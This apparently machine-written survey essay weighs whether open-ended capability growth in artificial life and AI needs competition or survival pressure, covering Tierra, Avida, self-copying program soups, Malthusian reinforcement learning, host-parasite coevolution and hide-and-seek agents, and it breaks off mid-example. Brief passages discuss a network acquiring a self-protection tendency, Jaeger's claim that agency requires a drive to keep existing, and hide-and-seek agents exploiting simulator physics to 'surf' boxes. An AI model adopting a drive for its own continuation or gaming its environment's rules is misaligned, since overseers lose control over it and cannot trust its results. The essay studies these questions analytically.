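# Whether open-ended capability growth needs competition or survival pressure

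## What open-ended growth is and what counts as pressure

Open-ended growth is the continued production of new and more capable behaviour, with no built-in stopping point. The standard examples are biological evolution, which over almost four billion years led from self-copying molecules to animals that do mathematics, and human technology. Researchers in artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce the processes of living things in software, have tried to produce open-ended growth for more than sixty years. Machine-learning researchers now pursue it too, because they want systems that keep improving after their designers run out of tasks to set.

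The famous cases of capability growth involve rivalry. Organisms competed for food and mates, and most lineages died out. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, improved by playing against itself. Capability may keep growing only where something can lose or die, or rivalry may merely have accompanied the actual cause of growth. Finding out which is true requires distinguishing some terms that are usually used together.

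### What grows

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a system produce a series of "artifacts", such as designs or game strategies, and tries to predict later ones. The observer's error in predicting the artifact at time T, after studying everything up to time t, is ℓ(t, T). The system is novel if later artifacts always include some that are harder to predict, meaning that for every t and every T > t, some T′ > T has E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. It is learnable if more study always makes an artifact easier to predict, meaning that E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T. An open-ended system is both novel and learnable. A television showing static stops being novel once the observer learns the statistics of the noise, because after that no frame is more surprising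 than another. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary, unrelated channels, the system is not learnable, because watching the earlier channels does not help the observer predict the next one.

This definition doesn't mention capability, the measured ability to do tasks, which is a separate quantity. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended because its successive versions kept finding moves that professionals thought improbable and could then learn from, even though all of that growth was within Go. They also distinguish growth without limit from growth up to some time horizon. AdA, an agent that learns in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants, kept acquiring new skills for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off.

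Open-ended growth can also mean growth in structural complexity. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (Cisneros, 2022) defines it as the spontaneous generation of new levels of complexity without settling into equilibrium, but complexity is hard to measure. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) points out that two common measures, Shannon entropy and the length of the shortest program that reproduces an object, rise steadily with disorder, so random noise scores highest.

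A population can even gain abilities while its copying code shrinks. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, started with about half a million random 32-byte programs and waited for some of them to begin copying themselves. The first successful copiers used all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the population could solve fewer arithmetic tasks. Later, a more compact copier that needed only a few bytes to reproduce took over. Task-solving code moved into the free space, and the number of solved tasks recovered and rose.

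An ecosystem can grow richer by adding new specialists, even if they are no more capable overall than earlier ones. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) therefore distinguishes open-endedness, the endless generation of novel complexity, from open-ended learning, which should produce a single agent of increasing general ability.

### Why a fixed task runs out

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) begins with a solitaire version of Go, in which one player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is a line of stones along the edge. Once a learner finds it by trial and error, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, White's stones block Black's expansion and each player must respond to the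 other's plans. The result is Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

On this view, much AI research resembled solitaire. Each time an agent mastered an environment, researchers had to build another. Leibo and colleagues call the task of producing enough interesting environments the "problem problem". *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) describes the same limit from the learner's side. Reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards for their own actions, can in principle generate data for ever. But in a small, unchanging world they converge on repeating the same actions in the same situations, so they stop producing new data and stop learning.

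When several learners adapt to one another, each keeps changing the challenges the others face. The resulting sequence of challenges is called an autocurriculum. Coevolution is the evolutionary version: faster cheetahs put slow gazelles at a disadvantage, and faster gazelles do the same to slow cheetahs. In self-play, a system learns by interacting with current or past copies of itself, so its partner is never far too strong or too weak. TD-Gammon, the first program to play backgammon competitively with human experts, learned this way. Autocurricula don't guarantee growth, since self-play can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. They can also arise without hostility, because groups that solve one problem of cooperation tend to run into another.

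The Go example cannot show whether opposition or new positions mattered, because White both opposes Black and supplies positions that Black has never seen, and the solitaire game lacks both. A teacher who set a new territory puzzle whenever the learner solved the last one would also raise the ceiling, until the puzzles ran out. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, doubt that the puzzles would last, because no human designer could devise a series of tasks rich enough to continue without limit. That is a good objection to writing tasks by hand, but it leaves open whether an automatic source of problems has to be a rival.

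### Three things that go by the name of pressure

People who say that growth needs pressure may mean a filter, a problem source, or scarcity. A filter decides which variants or updates a system keeps. A problem source supplies new problems once the system has solved the old ones. Scarcity means there aren't enough resources for every variant, and it usually eliminates some of them. In nature all three occur together, but they are easy to separate in small cases.

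*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives an example of a filter on its own, in which two strains of bacteria with different division times grow in more broth than they can use. Suppose one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30. After ten hours, the faster strain has doubled 30 times and the slower one 20 times, so if they started in equal numbers, the faster strain now outnumbers the slower by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand to one. This is natural selection, even though no cell has starved or faced a new problem. Lewontin concludes that competition for a scarce resource is not an integral part of Darwin's argument.

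AdA with its learning switched off would have a problem source without a filter. Its simulator could keep supplying tasks from its 25 billion variants, but the agent's ability would not change. A population of programs would have elimination without a filter if a lottery deleted half of them every hour and copied the rest to fill the gaps. Every program would always be at risk of deletion, but the population could improve only by luck because deletion would not depend on what the programs do.

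Scarcity can create survival pressure, competitive pressure or both. Survival pressure is selection in which a variant that fails to maintain or copy itself disappears. Competitive pressure exists when a reward, or a chance to reproduce, depends on doing better than others. Lewontin quotes Darwin's remark that a plant at the edge of a desert struggles for life against the drought, which is survival pressure without a rival. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes the reverse, competition without survival pressure, in a simulation with language-model agents. Under moderate survival pressure, 9 to 14 per cent of the agents' actions were attacks. When every agent survived but not every agent got to reproduce, the agents still competed for mates but did not attack each other.

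Published lists of what open-ended evolution requires mostly come down to a filter and a problem source. Soros and Stanley propose four conditions:

- Individuals must meet a minimal criterion, a fixed and non-trivial requirement, before they reproduce.
- The evolution of new individuals must create new ways of meeting that criterion.
- Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
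- Nothing in the representation may cap how large and complex they can become.

Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, lists five requirements for open-ended evolution: robustly reproducing individuals, a medium that allows practically unlimited variety, parents that can have offspring more complex than themselves, mutational paths from one viable form to another, and a "drive" for continued evolution. Taylor says that the selection pressure behind this drive can come from competition for a limited resource or from environmental conditions. Either way, the drive lasts only if the adaptive landscape (the map of which variants do well) keeps changing.

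Soros and Stanley tested one of their conditions in Chromaria, a simulated world of coloured creatures. Each creature wanders out from the centre, looks for a spot that matches its own colours, and gets one attempt to plant itself there. Every creature that succeeds eventually reproduces, and the program removes any that fails. When the list of parents reaches its limit of 100, the oldest drops out, regardless of how well it performed. Planted bodies stay where they are and give later creatures new colours to match, so the population creates its own new challenges. In the control version, the creatures could not sense one another, which removed those challenges but kept the same planting requirement. After 50,000 reproductions, the average variance in the creatures' paths was 1,272.9 in the full version and 379.8 in the control. In a second world, the figures were 1,579.4 and 625.3.

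This is an early result, with five runs per version in each world, and it measures the variety of routes rather than ability at anything. Creatures may also still compete, since they can plant on top of one another and cover the colours beneath. A creature that fails to plant is eliminated without offspring, but both versions had that rule. Neither version ranked the creatures that met the criterion, and the world stalled because new problems stopped appearing.

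### Why gradient descent is a filter but not survival pressure

Most current AI systems learn by gradient descent. A neural network has a long list of adjustable numbers θ, its weights, and a loss function L(θ) that scores how badly it does on some task. At each step, the training program calculates which small change in the weights would lower the loss fastest and makes that change: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the step size. Gradient descent is a very efficient filter that steers every update towards better performance on the task.

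A network in training does not have to do anything to stay in existence. The training program stores the weights, copies them and carries them into the next step. Even if the network gets every answer wrong, the next update starts from its weights and shifts them. If a network had a tendency to protect itself, training would strengthen that tendency only where it also lowered the loss. The same is true when there is an opponent, since the loser of a self-play game gets an update just as the winner does.

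In the experiments of Cicala and colleagues, each program is tested on a polynomial. A program that computes it correctly for three inputs is certain to qualify for an interaction with another program, while one that fails has a 30 per cent chance. The interaction only gives a program an opportunity to copy itself, because the experimenters' system never does the copying. A perfect solver with no copying code therefore gets overwritten by a neighbour that has some, so everything else a program does depends on its ability to maintain itself. Companies retire some AI models and build on others, which is a kind of elimination, but people do the copying.

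### Who holds what

The strong claim is that growth needs rivalry or elimination. On survival, Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that an organism manufactures itself, so its primary goal is to keep existing. Jaeger holds that agency requires such a drive and that true general intelligence requires agency. This conclusion follows largely from the definition, since Jaeger counts setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence. Jaeger also grants that algorithms may outperform people at specific tasks, so the argument is more about agency than measured capability.

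In *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, Zare (2026) proposes replacing gradient descent entirely with blind variation among units that compete for finite computational energy and dissolve if they run short. Zare's reason is that evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence without a designed objective. But a single case can't show that no other process would work. Hannun makes the comparison with flight, which evolved four separate times, though engineers still did better by working from aeronautics.

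Other papers emphasize rivalry. *Embodied Artificial Intelligence through Distributed Adaptive Control* (2017) proposes that a "cognitive arms race" between embodied agents is a fundamental driving force towards general intelligence. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) reports an experiment in which a team of defenders trained for 500 episodes against an attacker that acted at random. The team hardly improved on random play, spreading out at a rate of 13.2 per cent and focusing its efforts at 9.3 per cent. The paper concludes that co-evolution is the primary driver of strategic complexity.

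The weak claim is that competition or danger helps when other conditions are also present. *Neural MMO* (2019), which describes a game world for large numbers of learning agents, calls competition a "curriculum magnifier" and not a curriculum in itself, meaning that it adds little where the environment has little to offer. Leibo and colleagues also make the weak claim, and they count cooperation as a driver alongside competition. So do Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, who think that arms races alone eventually stop producing innovation, and that lasting innovation also requires social relationships and the merging of individuals into larger units. On mortality, *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) suggests that agents which can fail to maintain themselves may turn out more robust and more trustworthy. But these pressures don't help reliably. *The Energy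 Society* (2026) cites one study in which competitive survival pressure made language models worse at a debate task, and another in which survival incentives led to more cooperative societies.

The opposing claim is that cooperation or a service objective (a training goal set by how well a system does tasks that people want done) is enough for open-ended growth. Hannun comes close to the service version, arguing that complexity in machine learning has to come from more diverse and more difficult objectives, which models must grow to meet, but adds that this trend alone does not amount to open-ended learning. *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution* (2025) compares two breeding schemes over 5,000 generations of 100 agents. Median fitness reached 149 with cooperation and 48.5 without. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), self-copying programs that had to earn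 energy by solving tasks jointly settled on strategies that did not destroy their partners. Both results count against the idea that rivalry must beat cooperation. But both experiments keep selection, and the second keeps survival pressure in full, so they cannot show that growth continues without such pressure.

### What evidence would separate the claims

A system whose capability kept rising without rivals or elimination would disprove the strong claim. But nobody can watch a system forever; AdA, for example, looked open-ended for a month. A practical test therefore has to compare two systems with the same computing power and equally fresh problems, only one of which has rivals, to see which stalls first.

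The random attacker in *Co-Evolving Complexity* was neither a competent opponent nor a source of new difficulties, so the comparison has the same flaw as solitaire Go. The experiment needed another condition, in which the attacks get harder as the defenders improve but the attacker gains nothing by beating them. Chromaria is the better model because it removes one component and keeps the rest. *Genesis* (2026) takes this approach further, with a platform that removes the fitness function entirely to find out which parts of the design the dynamics depend on.

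A comparison by Cicala and colleagues comes close to the test needed for survival pressure. Populations that evolved in isolation on a single hard polynomial consistently failed to solve it, even with explicit rewards for partial progress. When the experimenters split the population into niches with different polynomials and let programs from different niches meet occasionally, solvers of the hard ones emerged reliably. In both arrangements, programs had to copy themselves or vanish, so survival pressure was not enough, and the supply of intermediate problems made the difference. The comparison did not test whether that supply would have been enough without survival pressure.

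Any such test must also measure capability on tasks that neither side sets. *MatrixWorld* (2023) notes that an arms race can continue without making either side more successful, as when predators keep evolving but catch no larger share of their prey. Counter-adaptation also need not produce stronger or more general skills. A win rate of one half against an equally matched rival doesn't show whether both sides are improving quickly or not at all.

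## Survival selection among self-copying programs and learning agents

Around 1990, artificial-life researchers began building worlds in which computer programs last only if they copy themselves. The programs share a block of memory, where each can write a copy of itself, and random errors occasionally change an instruction. Once the memory is full, each new copy replaces an older program. Lineages that copy themselves quickly and accurately become more common, and the rest disappear.

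Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes the best known of these worlds, Tierra. Its memory held 60,000 instructions, and its first program, written by hand, had 80 instructions and could only copy itself. Each program had a simulated processor, and the processors took turns running for short slices of time. When the memory filled up, the operating system deleted old and faulty programs to make room. Ray set the programs no task. He argued that if the simulator did the copying, its designer would also have to decide in advance what to select for, and that selection of that kind "can never be as creative as natural selection".

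Survival pressure alone produced a small ecology of parasites that fed off other programs, hosts that were immune to them, and hyper-parasites that stole processor time. But the easiest way for a program to copy itself faster was to become shorter. According to the University of Delaware's *Messenger*, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

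In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish removed the advantage that short programs have in Tierra by giving longer programs proportionally more processor time. Standish then estimated how many of each program's instructions affected its behaviour towards other programs. Over six billion executed instructions, program length rose from 80 to as much as 526, but the estimated number of instructions that mattered did not rise. It was about 70 for the 80-instruction program present at the start, and about 34 for a 397-instruction program that appeared more than halfway through. Standish admits that the run was fairly short, but the usual explanation for the lack of growth is that Tierra's environment is simple and programs soon exhaust its possibilities.

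Selection for survival can also destroy variety that later growth might have used. In *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks*, Guttenberg, Virgo and Penn (2018) point out that when variants multiply exponentially, the fittest tends to drive out all the others. The population then loses whatever the others had discovered and has no lasting tendency to move towards new forms instead of back to old ones.

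### How copying starts without a goal

Ray had to write Tierra's first self-copying program by hand, but Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) showed in *Computational Life* that such programs can also arise from random code, with no fitness function. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random 64-byte strings and treated each string as a program in BFF, a very small language whose programs can overwrite themselves. The system repeatedly joined two random strings end to end, ran the result and split it back into two. If the first program copied itself over the second, the soup then held two copies of it. Self-copying programs took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds of pairing.

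Once programs could copy themselves, survival pressure improved the copying. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues repeated the experiment with machine code for the Z80, a real microprocessor, the first copiers moved their code in small pieces. Sturdier programs that used the chip's block-copy instructions usually replaced them later. But in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the soup of programs stayed random even after billions of executions. The shortest copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. Copiers planted in the soup often took over quickly, but none arose without help, and survival selection could not begin without one.

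Agüera y Arcas and colleagues thought that the first copiers came mainly from programs modifying themselves and each other. A follow-up in *BFF* from the same Google team, by Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), revises this. Using a detector that recognises a copier as soon as it appears, they found that the soup of interacting programs went through about 5 million programs before producing one. Drawing completely random strings took 29 million, but drawing strings in which about half the bytes were working instructions took only 450,000, and one further adjustment reduced this to 94,000. Slowly mutating programs that never interacted could also produce a copier after fewer programs than the soup, at about 1.9 million.

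These figures depend heavily on the researchers' choice of bytes. When every byte was equally likely, mutation at similar rates needed between 200 and 950 million programs. Still, a blind search without selection can produce the first copier, which then cannot spread without interacting with other programs.

### Paying programs for logic

Avida, a later system inspired by Tierra, gives programs tasks besides copying themselves. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues filled a grid of 3,600 cells with copies of one 50-instruction program that could reproduce but not do any logic. Each offspring killed and replaced the program in one of the eight neighbouring cells or in its parent's own cell. Programs needed processor time to copy themselves, and could earn more of it by solving logic problems.

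Each problem requires a program to compute a particular logic function of one or two 32-bit strings. The only logic instruction, nand, gives 0 where both inputs are 1 and 1 everywhere else, so programs must build all the other functions from it. Performing a function that needs at least n nand operations multiplies a program's processor time by 2ⁿ. The hardest of the nine functions, EQU, marks the positions where two strings agree. It needs five operations, so performing it multiplies processor time by 32. Because the rewards multiply, a program that performs all nine functions gets 2²⁵, or about 33 million, times as much processor time as a program of the same length that performs none.

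When Lenski and colleagues rewarded all nine functions, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. Removing the reward for one or two of the simpler functions made little difference, and 124 of 360 populations still evolved it. When only EQU was rewarded, none of 50 populations evolved it, even though they tried more programs, about 21.5 million on average against 12.2 million. Programs faced the same threat of replacement in every version, so the threat cannot explain why EQU evolved in some versions and not in others.

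Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. Its first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, of which 35 were essential for EQU, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. The mutation just before the one that produced EQU had disabled NAND, one of the easiest functions, and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Yet when the researchers reversed that earlier mutation in the program that performed EQU, it lost the ability to do so. Across the 23 populations that evolved EQU, 20 of the mutations that completed the function would have been harmful if EQU had not been rewarded.

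Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they rigged the experiment by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They reply that evolutionary theory requires such steps, since complex features grow out of simpler ones that were already useful. This is a good answer about biology, but in Avida people chose the steps and set the rewards, and the list of rewarded tasks ends at EQU. Standish likewise attributes the rise of complexity in Avida to the arithmetical tasks that its designers added. Other Avida experiments, such as those in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, add parasites that evolve alongside their hosts.

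### Making copying and task-solving evolve together

Avida's ancestor can already copy itself, and solving a task directly speeds up its copying. Cicala and colleagues took away both of these aids in their soup of random programs, which are written in Z80 code and live on 32 separate grids, called niches, with 16,384 programs each. Every niche has its own polynomial to compute: 18 are linear, 10 quadratic and 4 cubic. One round goes as follows:

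1. Each program has a 1 in 64 chance of having one random byte replaced.
2. The system selects programs and gives each a partner. In 95 per cent of cases the partner is a neighbour in the same niche, and in the other 5 per cent it is a random program from anywhere in the world.
3. The selected program takes the test on its niche's polynomial, with three different whole numbers from 0 to 15 as inputs. Values above 255 wrap round to zero.
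4. A program that fails keeps its baseline probability of 0.3 of interacting. For a program that passes, the probability rises to 1 − 0.3k/512, where k is the average number of instructions it ran and 512 is the maximum.
5. In an interaction, the system joins the two programs into a 64-byte string, runs it from the first byte and splits it again. The two halves replace the original programs, whatever they now contain.

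The Z80 has no multiply instruction, so a program that computes n² has to add n repeatedly in a loop, and that loop has to fit in the space its copying code leaves free.

Pressure to solve tasks also sped up changes in how programs copied themselves. The compact copiers that left room for arithmetic eventually took over even without tasks, because they withstand mutation better than bulky ones, but they spread much faster with tasks. When Cicala and colleagues disabled the block-copy instructions these programs relied on, populations under task pressure consistently evolved a loop that copies one byte at a time. Populations without tasks still faced survival pressure, but they had still not completed the change after ten million rounds.

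Without exchange between niches, the populations solved nothing beyond linear polynomials. They did much better at an exchange rate of 5 per cent but solved fewer tasks at 50 per cent, perhaps because newcomers overwrote partial solutions before these could spread.

Cicala and colleagues also ran the whole world of 524,288 programs on one polynomial at a time, which gave each task 32 times the population of a niche. These runs solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest, so small population size doesn't explain the failure of isolated populations. Selecting directly for a hard task often fails in this way, which is one reason for using novelty search, a method that rewards variants for being different.

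In the linked niches, programs that solved hard polynomials tended to descend from programs in particular easier niches. Cicala and colleagues used one common line of descent to set a fixed sequence of tasks: 2n, n² + n, 2n² + n, n³ + n² + n, and n³ + n² + n + 3. Every niche had the same task and moved to the next once a program had solved it. Populations given this sequence did markedly better on quadratic and cubic tasks than those given the more obvious order of n, n², n³ and so on. The researchers could design the better sequence only after seeing it emerge in the linked niches.

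### The cost of having to copy oneself

A control experiment shows what the programs could do when they no longer had to copy themselves. Whenever two programs interact in this version, the system overwrites the second with an exact copy of the first. The niches, the tasks, the test and the rate of exchange are unchanged. Cicala and colleagues ran each version 2,000 times:

| Tasks | Runs that solved them when programs copied themselves | Runs that solved them when the system did the copying |
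|---|---|---|
| Linear (18) | large majority | large majority |
| Quadratic (10) | about 50–60% | over 96% on average |
| Cubic (4) | 3.8–7.0% | 21.0–30.8% |

Having to copy themselves to survive made the programs considerably worse at the hard tasks. One reason is that the copying code takes up space. One program that evolved under hard-wired copying computes n + 1 in 3 bytes, while a self-copying program for the same task uses 9. The other reason is that a faulty copying routine damages the offspring, whereas the system copies exactly.

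Some of the behaviour that evolved in the self-copying programs only reduced this burden. Copying during the test achieves nothing, and the steps it uses lower a program's chance of interacting. The memory register that holds the input is usually non-zero during the test and always zero at the start of an interaction. Some lineages evolved to use this difference to skip their copying code during the test, which saved 32 to 46 steps. This is sophisticated behaviour for a 32-byte program, but it doesn't make the program any better at polynomials.

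Self-copying led to more varied routes to a given task. Most runs with hard-wired copying reached the task from the same earlier niche, while runs with self-copying reached it from different ones. Raising the mutation rate in the hard-wired version didn't make its routes as varied, so noise alone doesn't explain the difference. The evidence for these routes is indirect, because Cicala and colleagues label each program with the last solved niche that contributed material to its line, and the useful code may have come from somewhere else. The variety brought no measured benefit. It could be valuable where the usual route is blocked, but the experiment did not include such a case.

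In the control, a program is still eliminated when another overwrites it, and passing the test still makes a program more likely to overwrite others. The programs were better off without the work of maintaining themselves.

### Crowding without death

Learning agents can live under the pressure of a growing population without any of them having to die. Leibo, Wheelwright and colleagues (2018), in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, take their idea from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that rising incomes lead to rising populations. In their method, many copies of a game run side by side as "islands". All members of a "species" share one neural network, which learns from the experience of every member. Each species also has a probability μ(i) of sending any given member to island i. After each episode, the program adjusts these probabilities to increase

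Σᵢ μ(i) · (φᵢ − η log μ(i)),

where φᵢ is the average reward that the species earned on island i. The φᵢ term sends more members to islands where the species did well. The other term, with its weight η, keeps a few members on the poorer islands. Success therefore brings crowding, and a strategy that worked for a few agents may fail for many.

Leibo and colleagues tested this with a game called Clamity. Agents start as young clams that can swim around a map and settle at any time. A settled clam grows a shell and filters food from the water, but it can never move again. Rich patches of nutrients lie more than ten steps from the start. An agent alone on the map earns less for every step it delays, so ordinary training teaches it to settle immediately, and it never finds the patches. In a crowd, clams whose shells touch get no food. That gives agents a reason to spread out, and some find the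 patches.

The researchers then tested each agent alone on an island, so the scores measure what it had learned and not whether it could beat a rival. Agents trained with the Malthusian method consistently swam to the patches, while agents trained only on solitary islands never did. Another group, which received a curiosity bonus for reaching situations they predicted badly, found the patches only occasionally.

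Agents did not need changing population sizes to discover the patches. Those trained in a constant crowd of 32 also found them, though less consistently, and eventually went back to settling immediately. The crowd seems to have driven the exploration, while the changing numbers helped agents keep what they had learned. But penalising a lone agent for settling near the start could also have pushed it outwards, and the experiment did not test this.

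Nothing dies in this method. The total number of individuals stays constant, so a species that grows on one island shrinks on another, which Leibo and colleagues compare to migration. A species that does badly everywhere keeps its network and continues learning. The Clamity result is therefore evidence for competitive pressure, in the form of crowding, but not for survival pressure.

In a second game, Allelopathy, the agents benefited from one another's success. Two kinds of shrub suppress each other's growth, and an agent earns more the longer it keeps to one kind. A specialist in one kind therefore clears away plants that hold back the other specialist's food. Four species of 240 members earned more, in total and per individual, than a single species of 960. Both arrangements had changing populations, so the advantage came from having separate networks. A single network has to learn both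 diets and when to follow each, whereas separate species can divide the diets between them.

### How much survival contributed

Survival pressure reliably improved copying. Copying programs became shorter in Tierra and sturdier in the Z80 soups. The gain in capability was real but narrow, and copying 32 bytes leaves limited room for improvement. Logic and arithmetic evolved where designers rewarded them, and the hard tasks evolved only when easier ones were rewarded too. Cicala and colleagues raised the limit on capability by adding tasks. When they doubled the number of niches to 64 and added polynomials up to the sixth degree, a program evolved that computes n⁶ + n² + n, still within 32 bytes.

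The credit can't be divided into percentages between replacement and the designers' tasks, because rewarding a task in these worlds works by changing which programs reproduce. Replacement filtered the programs, and the designers' tasks determined most of what it filtered for. The hard-wired control suggests that such a filter works better when the programs don't have to copy themselves. Testing whether the filter needs elimination at all would require running the same niches with a store that keeps every past solver available. The experiments so far show that elimination can work as a filter, but not that growth depends on it.

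Nine logic functions or 64 polynomials eventually run out. Tierra's parasites, by contrast, confronted their hosts with problems that nobody had written.

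## Arms races between opponents

Parasites pose a different problem from a logic function because they evolve too. When a host population evolves a defence, any parasites that can get round it multiply, so the hosts need a new defence. Biologists call this escalation an arms race. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen argued that a population must therefore keep adapting as fast as its competitors just to do as well as before. He named this idea after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is (Simione and Nolfi, 2019, *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*).

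An opponent in a game can be a source of problems in the same way. For example, once a chess program learns to protect its king, its opponent has to find another way to win.

The opponent also has to be about as strong as the learner. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that a novice program trained only against a grandmaster would probably never win, and so would have no successes to learn from. In a common training method, the program scales its update after each game by R − b, where R is the result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and b is the learner's average result. If the learner loses every game, R and b are both −1, so the update is zero, as it is if the learner always wins. If the learner wins with probability p, the average of (R − b)² is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when p is one half and about 0.04 when p is 0.99. Self-play keeps p close to one half without anyone adjusting the difficulty.

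### Digital hosts and parasites

Avida, where self-copying programs earn resources by computing logic functions, allows a direct test of how opponents affect capability growth. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) let host programs obtain the resource they needed by computing any of nine functions, with no extra reward for harder ones. A parasite, also a self-copying program, could infect any host that computed at least one of the same functions, and then took 80 per cent of the host's processor time. All hosts and parasites started with NOT, one of the two easiest functions.

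The researchers ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without, for nearly 8,000 generations at the first hosts' rate of reproduction. EQU, the hardest function, evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the others. Although people still chose the nine functions, parasites therefore produced much of the effect that graded rewards had in the experiment by Lenski and colleagues, where 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU.

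The hosts became more complex because the parasites kept their old functions. A host can escape infection by switching to a function that the parasites don't compute, but the first new function was nearly always NAND, which is as easy as NOT. If the parasites had lost their old functions, hosts could have alternated between the two indefinitely. But a typical parasite computed four or five functions, while most hosts computed only one, so going back to an abandoned function gave no protection. The hosts had to move on to unused functions, which were usually harder. Zaman and colleagues therefore credit the parasite population's "memory" of earlier hosts, and reject a simple arms race as a sufficient explanation.

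Several further treatments changed one part of this arrangement at a time:

| Parasites | Complexity of the hosts' hardest functions |
|---|---|
| None | Low |
| One host and one parasite at a time, each answering the other for 50 rounds | No higher than without parasites |
| Evolving freely, then removed halfway through | Above the level without parasites, below full coevolution |
| A varied population, frozen as it was halfway through an earlier run | Above the level without parasites, below full coevolution |
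| A replay of the changing parasites from an earlier run | Above the level without parasites, below full coevolution |
| Evolving freely throughout | Highest |

The one-on-one treatment is the purest arms race in the table, and it produced no measurable gain. Varied parasites helped even when they could not respond to the hosts, but responsive ones helped much more. In 30 of the replayed runs, the hosts drove the parasites extinct, which ended the supply of problems. No treatment included a source of problems that responded to the hosts without gaining anything from them, such as a program that blocked whichever functions had become common. The experiment therefore shows that responsive problems matter, but not whether they have to come from a rival.

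The growth in complexity also levelled off. When Zaman and colleagues started with hosts that computed only EQU, complexity fell at first as hosts escaped parasites by switching to simpler functions. It then settled at about the level that populations starting from NOT had reached. Parasites maintained a higher level of complexity but did not keep raising it. Hosts that had evolved with parasites were also better at changing. Mutations that swapped one function for another in a single step were more than ten times as common in them.

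### Self-play and hide-and-seek

The best-known success of self-play is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from their rules, without studying human games, and overtook the strongest existing programs in all three. For each position, AlphaZero's neural network estimated how promising each move was and who was likely to win. A search procedure used these estimates to explore possible continuations, and it usually found better moves than the network alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the move the search chose and the winner of the game.

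As in other self-play, AlphaZero's training did not eliminate players for losing. Self-play gave the network positions of suitable difficulty, but the search corrected its moves, so not all of the instruction came from the opponent. AlphaZero shows that competition with a copy can sustain improvement across a very wide range of skill, but not how much of that improvement the competition caused.

Hide-and-seek produced a more visible sequence of problems. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and as many seekers in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders received +1 at each moment when all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. Each game began with a preparation phase in which the seekers could not move. The agents could move the boxes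 and ramps and lock them in place, but they received no reward for touching them.

The strategies appeared in this order:

1. Seekers learned to chase, and hiders to run away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters by moving boxes together and locking them.
3. About 75 million games later, seekers used ramps to climb into the shelters.
4. After another 10 million games, hiders took the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there.
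5. After about 380 million games in total, seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb on top of it and "surf" it to the shelter. The physics of the simulation let an agent push itself along while holding the box beneath it.
6. Hiders responded by locking every box before building their shelter.

The researchers had expected the sequence to end with the locked ramps. They still describe the space of strategies in this world as bounded, and think agents are unlikely to get beyond these six stages. The sequence also depended on how varied the world was. When Baker and colleagues randomised the rooms and objects less, fewer stages appeared, even though the agents had the same incentive to beat one another.

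The researchers compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents that had no opponents and were rewarded for curiosity. One version counted how often an agent had been in each situation and rewarded it for reaching rare ones. When the program counted only the positions of the boxes, the agents moved around and handled the boxes a great deal. When it also counted rotation, speed and other details, they moved the boxes much less, because there were many easier ways to reach a rare situation. A more advanced curiosity method did only slightly better. So curiosity worked when people had picked out which details mattered, whereas the hide-and-seek agents found a use for the boxes without that help.

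Movement is a crude measure of ability, so the researchers also retrained the agents on five new tasks. Agents trained on hide-and-seek learned faster and finished slightly ahead on three of them: returning to a starting point after locking a box, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the curious agents on a counting task. They also learned to build a shelter a little more slowly than agents with no previous training, although hiders had done this millions of times, so much of what they had learned was evidently tied to the game. The comparison favours opponents over undirected curiosity, but it did not include a teacher that set increasingly difficult building and climbing tasks, which would have been a closer substitute for an opponent.

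### Going round in circles

An opponent that keeps changing does not necessarily keep improving. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose that two players each learn only how to beat the other's latest strategy:

1. Blue always plays rock, so Red learns to play paper.
2. Blue switches to scissors, so Red switches to rock.
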